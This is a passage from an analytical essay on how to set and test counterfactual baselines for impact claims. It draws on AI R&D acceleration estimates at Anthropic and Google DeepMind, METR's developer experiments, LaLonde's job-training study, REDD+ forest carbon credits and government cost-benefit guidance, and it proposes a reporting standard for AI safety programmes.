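Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and guesses that sustaining a doubled pace now takes about a 10-fold speed-up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold. Estimates from more objective data are lower. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding tools alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with the modelling.

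Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised an earlier staff survey as "mostly capturing vibes", with no clear link to any particular measure of productivity. It asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or have outsiders review it. The request is fair because reported speed-ups of 4x and 12x lead to opposite conclusions about whether progress has doubled.

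### A steady trend can hide a large effect

Suppose effective compute keeps growing ninefold a year, but would have grown only threefold without AI tools because easy ideas had run out. AI has then doubled the pace of progress on a log scale, even though growth is no faster than in earlier years. Under the July 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, a case like this does not cross the threshold.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI ever faster. If other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue unchanged. That makes sense for a warning system, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of AI's contribution. Someone estimating what would happen if a company had to stop using AI in its research needs the counterfactual, which in this example is half the current pace. The slowdown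 from other factors might also be temporary. If a chip shortage had been offsetting AI's contribution, progress could accelerate suddenly when the shortage ended.

### Has Anthropic crossed it?

METR investigated from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's internal capabilities index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

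That ratio depends on which earlier models form the baseline. According to Bot Mutiny, METR got 1.4 instead of 1.9 when it included every developer's models. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR also warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.6. The choice of recent models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could show a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no change in the underlying rate, but he considers that reading untenable once unreleased models are included.

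Even a real acceleration may have causes other than AI. When Mythos appeared, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed two other explanations for its high scores, chance and an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't repeat. METR has since become confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

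The table applies the policy's two tests: whether progress has reached double the old pace, and whether it has reached double the pace expected now without AI. The old pace, set at 1, is the fastest Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much.

| Case | Pace now | Pace now without AI | Ratio to old pace | Ratio to pace without AI | Doubled on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | No |
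| Extra computing power | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.05 | No |
| AI doubles an unchanged pace | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| METR's rough estimates | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.7 | No |

In the last row, AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, so the pace would have been 1.2 without it. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to pass both tests. METR's range includes 2.7, but its central estimate is well below that. Cotra thinks the threshold already looks crossed, but in summarizing it she mentions only the comparison with the past and the condition that AI is a plausible cause.

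Anthropic changed its position within three months. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor was above 2 overall, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

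On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. But outsiders can't check either statement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

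### Google's straight line

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported that Google's internal capability index had risen steadily.

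A steady index could mean that AI added little to research, perhaps because writing code was never what limited it, or that AI added a lot while other sources of progress declined. Neither case crosses the threshold under Anthropic's definition, so a company applying that rule would not need to distinguish between them. A government considering limits on the use of AI inside laboratories would, because such limits would barely slow progress in the first case but would slow it greatly in the second.

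Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. This is also a counterfactual claim, because it assumes the score would have matched the trend with the usual investment. The News International reported that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may have been describing later work or using a looser standard than the October report.

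### Developers who won't work without AI

An experiment can measure the counterfactual directly by having people do some tasks without AI, as METR did in early 2025 with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The programmers thought AI had made them more productive, which is a reason to be careful with the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report.

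METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits 4% faster, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. In February, METR (2026) warned that these figures were unreliable and probably too low. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put some off.

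Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks can make the measured time saving much too small. Suppose a programmer has five tasks that each take ten hours without AI and nine with it, and five that each take 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 150 hours to 55, a saving of 63%. If he submits only the first five, the measured saving is 10%.

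The tasks that people did submit had other problems. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long each task took. When they had AI, others chose different kinds of work or wrote more tests and documentation.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop people from choosing what to submit, but they might not resemble the work people do when AI is available. Assigning each programmer to use AI for every task or for none would also prevent selection between tasks, but METR expects even more people would then refuse to join. In May it published a survey instead, according to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore*. A survey can include the most enthusiastic AI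 users, but respondents have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

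## How can a baseline be tested and reported?

Researchers can check a baseline afterwards if many people or places went without the intervention. Such checks on job training and forest conservation revealed large errors in methods that experts had used for years.

### A training programme with a real control group

Without a randomised trial, an evaluator has to build the baseline from people who did not take part and adjust for how they differ from participants. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, tested how well this works by taking a programme that had a randomised trial and evaluating it as if it had none.

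In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration offered guaranteed jobs lasting 9 to 18 months at ten sites in the United States. The applicants were women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. The managers assigned places at random among qualified applicants, so those who missed out provide a sound baseline. In 1979, the women who got places earned $851 more (in 1982 dollars) than the women who did not. For men, the difference in 1978 was $886.

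LaLonde then ignored this control group and assembled others from two national surveys, as an evaluator without a trial would have to do. The table shows some of the results for men.

| Baseline | Estimated effect on yearly earnings |
|---|---|
| The trial's own control group | +$886 |
| Male household heads in a national survey, unadjusted | −$15,578 |
| The same men, adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$8,067 |
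| The same men, adjusted for all recorded differences, including past earnings | −$1,228 |
| Poor, jobless men in the other survey, adjusted for all recorded differences | +$1,466 |

The household heads had earned an average of $19,056 in 1975 and the trainees $3,066, so the unadjusted figure mostly reflects this existing gap. Adjustment removed most of the error, but the last two baselines still lead to opposite conclusions about whether the programme helped or harmed.

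A baseline can be badly wrong even if it fits the past, and a poor one can give the right answer by luck. A careful evaluator would look for a comparison group whose earnings had matched the trainees' before the programme began. LaLonde found one for the women, a group of 118 who had been on welfare in 1975 and out of work in 1976, and whose earlier earnings were within $77 of the trainees'. With this group as the baseline, every method he tried gave an effect of around $3,000, about three and a half times the trial's result. Another group gave $870, which was $19 from the trial's figure, but most economists would have rejected it because those women had earned about $1,500 more than the trainees beforehand.

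Comparing the women's earnings before and after the training would also have overstated its effect. Trainees earned $3,775 more in 1979 than in 1975, but the control group's earnings rose by $2,942 without the training. People often sign up for training after a run of bad luck, and many would have recovered without it. A before-and-after comparison has the same problem when a government adopts an AI safety rule just after an accident, since companies may become more careful after an accident even without a rule.

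The trial is also an imperfect benchmark. Interviewers lost touch with many participants, and the estimate for men is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. But that uncertainty is far too small to explain an error of nearly $9,000.

### Carbon credits for forests that were safe anyway

Under a scheme called REDD+, developers protect a tropical forest and sell carbon credits for the emissions they prevent. The number of credits depends on the developers' forecast of how much forest would disappear without the project, which they often base on past trends. If they forecast a loss of 1,000 hectares and only 200 disappear, they can claim credits for saving 800. But if only 250 would have disappeared without the project, they saved 50 hectares, a sixteenth of what they claimed.

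West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (*Science*), compared such forecasts for sites in six countries on three continents with what happened in similar unprotected forests. For each site, they built a "synthetic control", a mix of unprotected areas weighted to match the site's deforestation before the project started. They tested each mix on the last years before the project and discarded poorly matched sites, which left 26.

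Only six of the 26 sites showed some evidence of less deforestation than their controls. Developers of 18 projects with enough public data had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but only 5.5 million (6.2%) were justified by comparison with the controls. Projects in Peru did best, but the average loss in their baselines was 3,661 hectares a year, while the estimated saving was about 690 to 1,270 hectares, depending on which control areas were used.

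West and colleagues suggest three reasons. Developers may have extended alarming trends that no longer held, they usually kept the same baseline for ten years, and some may have inflated the baseline to sell more credits.

West and colleagues, who assessed the projects, also had to choose a baseline, and critics disputed their choice. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* that three of the four control areas for one project in Congolese rainforest were mostly savanna. When they removed a filter that West and colleagues had used to select control areas, the results for seven sites reversed. One Colombian site went from losing 7,000 hectares less forest than its control to losing 2,500 hectares more.

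One of these critics sat on an advisory group of Verra, the organisation that certifies the projects. This is a good reason to check the critics' arguments, but it doesn't refute them, and the savanna example is a serious criticism. However, correcting what they describe as two calculation errors raises the share of sound credits only from 6.1% to 9.8%.

Later studies support the main finding. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects and found that, in total, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations justified. The German research centre iDiv reports that a 2025 study of 52 projects found evidence of avoided deforestation behind only 13.2% of tradable credits. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in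 avoided deforestation carbon projects* concludes that unmeasured differences between the forests don't account for the gap, although errors in the evaluators' statistical models still might.

A conservation project can work even if its carbon credits are exaggerated. According to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, four in five of the 44 projects protected forest, and nine projects accounted for much of the excess credit. West and colleagues were more pessimistic, probably in part because they counted only statistically significant reductions. Likewise, a donor who learns that an AI safety charity has overstated its impact tenfold should find out what the remaining tenth cost before withdrawing support.

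### What carries over to AI safety

The central claim of AI safety work is that it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Nobody can check this against a comparison group, because we can observe only one world. Suppose someone thinks a programme is equally likely to have lowered the risk from 10% to 9% or to have done nothing. If no catastrophe happens, their probability that the programme worked should rise only from 50% to 50.3%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 9%, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 13,500 worlds with the programme and as many without it.

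However, much of an expected-response baseline consists of testable predictions about people. An analyst may predict that a rival will adopt a safeguard, a legislature will pass a law or another funder will pay for a project. Researchers tested a baseline in the Active Site biology trial and found that the control group's success rate was 6.6%, about half what experts had expected.

Funders could test their assumptions about replaceability by following up the proposals they narrowly reject. Suppose a funder believes that other donors would have paid for 70% of the projects it supports. If it tracks 40 near misses and only 12 find money elsewhere, the true share is probably closer to 30%. In the earlier example, where the project is worth 10 units and the other donor would otherwise have funded something worth 6, this change raises the gift's expected value from 7.2 units to 8.8. The test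 takes only a few emails a year, but it is imperfect because rejected proposals may be weaker and a rejection may discourage other donors.

Forecasts that separate the risk with and without safeguards are harder to score, because only one of the two conditions comes true. Over many policies, an evaluator can score whichever forecast applied. But governments tend to adopt safeguards when danger looks high, so forecasts of risk without safeguards can mostly be scored only in cases that looked safe. Good scores in those cases wouldn't show that the same forecasters can judge what would have happened without safeguards in a crisis.

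LaLonde's comparison group of 118 women shows that a baseline isn't necessarily reliable because it fits the historical record. A model can reproduce ten years of AI progress and still be wrong about how companies would have behaved without a particular law. The forest projects' ten-year baselines also suggest that analysts should update theirs regularly, especially since AI changes much faster than forests do. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% estimate for a large human-caused epidemic became doubtful within months.

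Organisations that estimate AI safety impact also have incentives to choose a favourable baseline, but the incentives differ. A safety charity looks more effective if its baseline assumes more danger, just as a forest project looks more effective if its baseline assumes more deforestation. An AI company that wants to release a model benefits from a baseline that already includes most of the danger, because the model then appears to add little.

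### The rules for government analysts

Circular A-4 is the US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on how to analyse regulations. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023. President Trump's January 2025 order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), told OMB to reinstate the 2003 version, and OMB did so that February (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*).

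The change made little difference to the advice on baselines. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), at George Washington University, compared the 2003 text with its draft replacement and found many of the same ideas in both. Both encourage agencies to forecast what would happen without the regulation, allowing for changes in markets, other regulations and outside conditions, and for how far people comply with existing rules. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice between them greatly affects the results, the 2003 Circular advises agencies to consider using more than one. Agencies should discuss how reasonable each baseline is, and they must measure benefits and costs against the same one.

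Under the UK's *Green Book*, officials should compare every option with business as usual, even where that would be unacceptable, so that ministers can see what each option adds. They should also test how sensitive their conclusions are to the main assumptions and calculate switching values, the points at which the recommendation would change.

Official rules don't guarantee good baselines. The Mercatus Center describes a project that graded the baselines in US agencies' analyses of 72 regulations from 2008 to 2010. The average score was 2.4 out of 5. For 19 of the regulations, the agency either gave no clear baseline or asserted one without evidence. An AI safety organisation that adopts similar rules therefore needs an outsider to check whether it follows them.

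### A standard for AI safety

These rules and the lessons from job training and forests suggest six things that anyone claiming an impact on AI risk should report. The table applies them to the $10 million programme from the first section, which leaves the risk of catastrophe at 9%. In this version, the funder will pay up to $20 million per percentage point.

| What to report | Entry for the programme |
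|---|---|
| The baseline and its date | A 9.7% risk of catastrophe without the programme, estimated in December 2026 |
| Whose responses it includes | Governments and AI companies respond to accidents as expected, and there is a 40% chance that another funder starts a similar programme within two years |
| Results under at least two alternatives | $0.9 million per point if nobody responds (20%), $10 million if no similar programme starts (10%), $50 million if one certainly does (9.2%) |
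| The switching value | 9.5% |
| Forecasts recorded in advance | The 40% chance of a similar programme, to check at the end of 2028 |
| Who chose the baseline, and what they gain from it | The programme's director, whose job depends on the grant |

To find the switching value, divide the programme's cost by the most the funder will pay per point and add the result to the risk that remains with the programme:

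b* = 9 + 10 / 20 = 9.5

The funder should pay only if the risk without the programme is at least 9.5%. The main baseline of 9.7% (9.68% before rounding) meets this threshold, so the programme removes 0.68 percentage points of risk at about $14.7 million per percentage point.

Hardly anyone can tell a 9.5% risk of catastrophe from a 9.7% one, but the funder can restate the switching value in terms of something easier to investigate. If q is the chance that somebody else starts a similar programme, the baseline is (10 − 0.8q)%, which falls to 9.5% when q is 62.5%. The funder can then ask other donors about their plans. If most say they would fund a similar programme, the funder should probably keep its money.

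The calculation holds the risk with the programme at 9%. If AI is only half as dangerous as the analyst believes, the programme lowers the risk by 0.34 percentage points at a cost of $29 million per point, which is too much. An analyst should also test the overall level of danger by changing the risks with and without the programme together.

The alternative baselines have to be ones that informed people actually believe. An evaluator could technically meet the standard with baselines of 20%, 19.6% and 19.2%, which would all give nearly the same cost per point. Letting a sceptic choose one of the alternatives would prevent this.

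Dating a baseline matters because organisations revise their assumptions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria and found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They warn that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise. Quietly lowering the baseline for a new model creates the same difficulty.

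Declaring an interest doesn't remove the bias it causes. Swinfield and colleagues consider it critical that people without a conflict of interest assess forest projects and that developers have less freedom to choose their methods. But they think these measures are insufficient unless someone later compares the results with a credible counterfactual. AI safety organisations can't make that comparison for catastrophes, so it is more important that someone independent chooses the baseline and that the observable parts are checked.

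### How published analyses compare

BlueDot's evaluation of its 2022 course does well on several items. BlueDot took its baseline from applicants' earlier plans and reported both the 105 alumni who had since entered the field and the 20 of them who had not been planning to. But the baseline leaves out how other people would have responded, including those who might otherwise have taken the same jobs, and BlueDot was evaluating its own course.

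Reporting a switching value would make the result more useful. Suppose a donor will pay £5,000 for each additional person in the field. The course cost £150,000, so it has to add 30 people to meet that standard. The 20 alone are not enough, so the course meets it only if at least ten of the other 85 would otherwise have stayed out of the field, which makes the switching value about 12%. A donor can judge whether 12% is plausible more easily than they can estimate exactly how many people the course added.

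Charles Jones's paper on national spending states its baseline, a world with no mitigation, and shows how the recommendation changes with the risk. His equation puts the switching value, the risk at which the recommendation changes, at about 0.24% over ten years. One weakness is that the survey figures he cites may already allow for some safety work. The paper would be easier to apply if it also reported results for a baseline that includes the protection that companies would pay for anyway.

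McGuire's study of Chinese chips includes a checkable forecast, and Epoch AI's later figures for 2026 are close to it. But the forecast assumes export controls, so its accuracy is little evidence of how many chips Huawei would have made without them. Of these three analyses, McGuire's falls furthest short of the standard as an estimate of the controls' effect, though it is a good guide to what China can produce.

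Company safety frameworks are mostly less informative. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Anthropic's rule on explaining comparisons with rivals covers part of the proposed standard, as does Chen and Alaga's recommendation that companies say whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI.

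### Is it worth the effort?

Most of this work takes little time, because an analyst who has calculated one result can repeat the calculation with a different baseline in minutes. The Center for AI Safety published the code for its models of field-building programmes, so readers can do this themselves. Forecasting what others will do and following up the forecasts takes longer. If that costs $20,000 in staff time, it covers its cost on a $10 million grant when it has at least a 0.2% chance of preventing the whole grant from being wasted. On a $50,000 grant, it would need at least a 40% chance.

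A small grant needs only a sentence or two naming the baseline and saying who else might have paid. US regulators also match effort to the stakes. The 2003 Circular calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty only for rules with economic effects of at least $1 billion a year. The effort can't be a serious obstacle for AI companies, since Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best practice already followed by any of the 12 companies on each criterion.

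False precision is a more serious worry, because a switching value of 9.5% may look scientific when the 9% behind it is a guess. But an analyst can use a switching value without knowing the baseline precisely. Someone who believes the risk without the programme is between 12% and 20% doesn't have to choose a number, because the whole range is above 9.5%. If their range were 9.2% to 10%, the estimate couldn't settle the decision, and reporting a single cost of $14.7 million per point would hide this.

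Showing several baselines can let readers pick the one they like. The evaluator can limit this by naming a main baseline before calculating the results and explaining why it is more plausible than the others. The order matters because an evaluator who saw all of LaLonde's estimates before choosing a baseline could have reported that the programme raised men's earnings by $1,466 or lowered them by $1,228, and defended either figure.

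Publishing a forecast may change the outcome. If a funder announces that another donor will probably pay for a project, that donor may ask why the funder doesn't pay, and the project may get nothing. The funder can avoid this by giving a dated copy to someone independent and publishing the forecast after both have decided.
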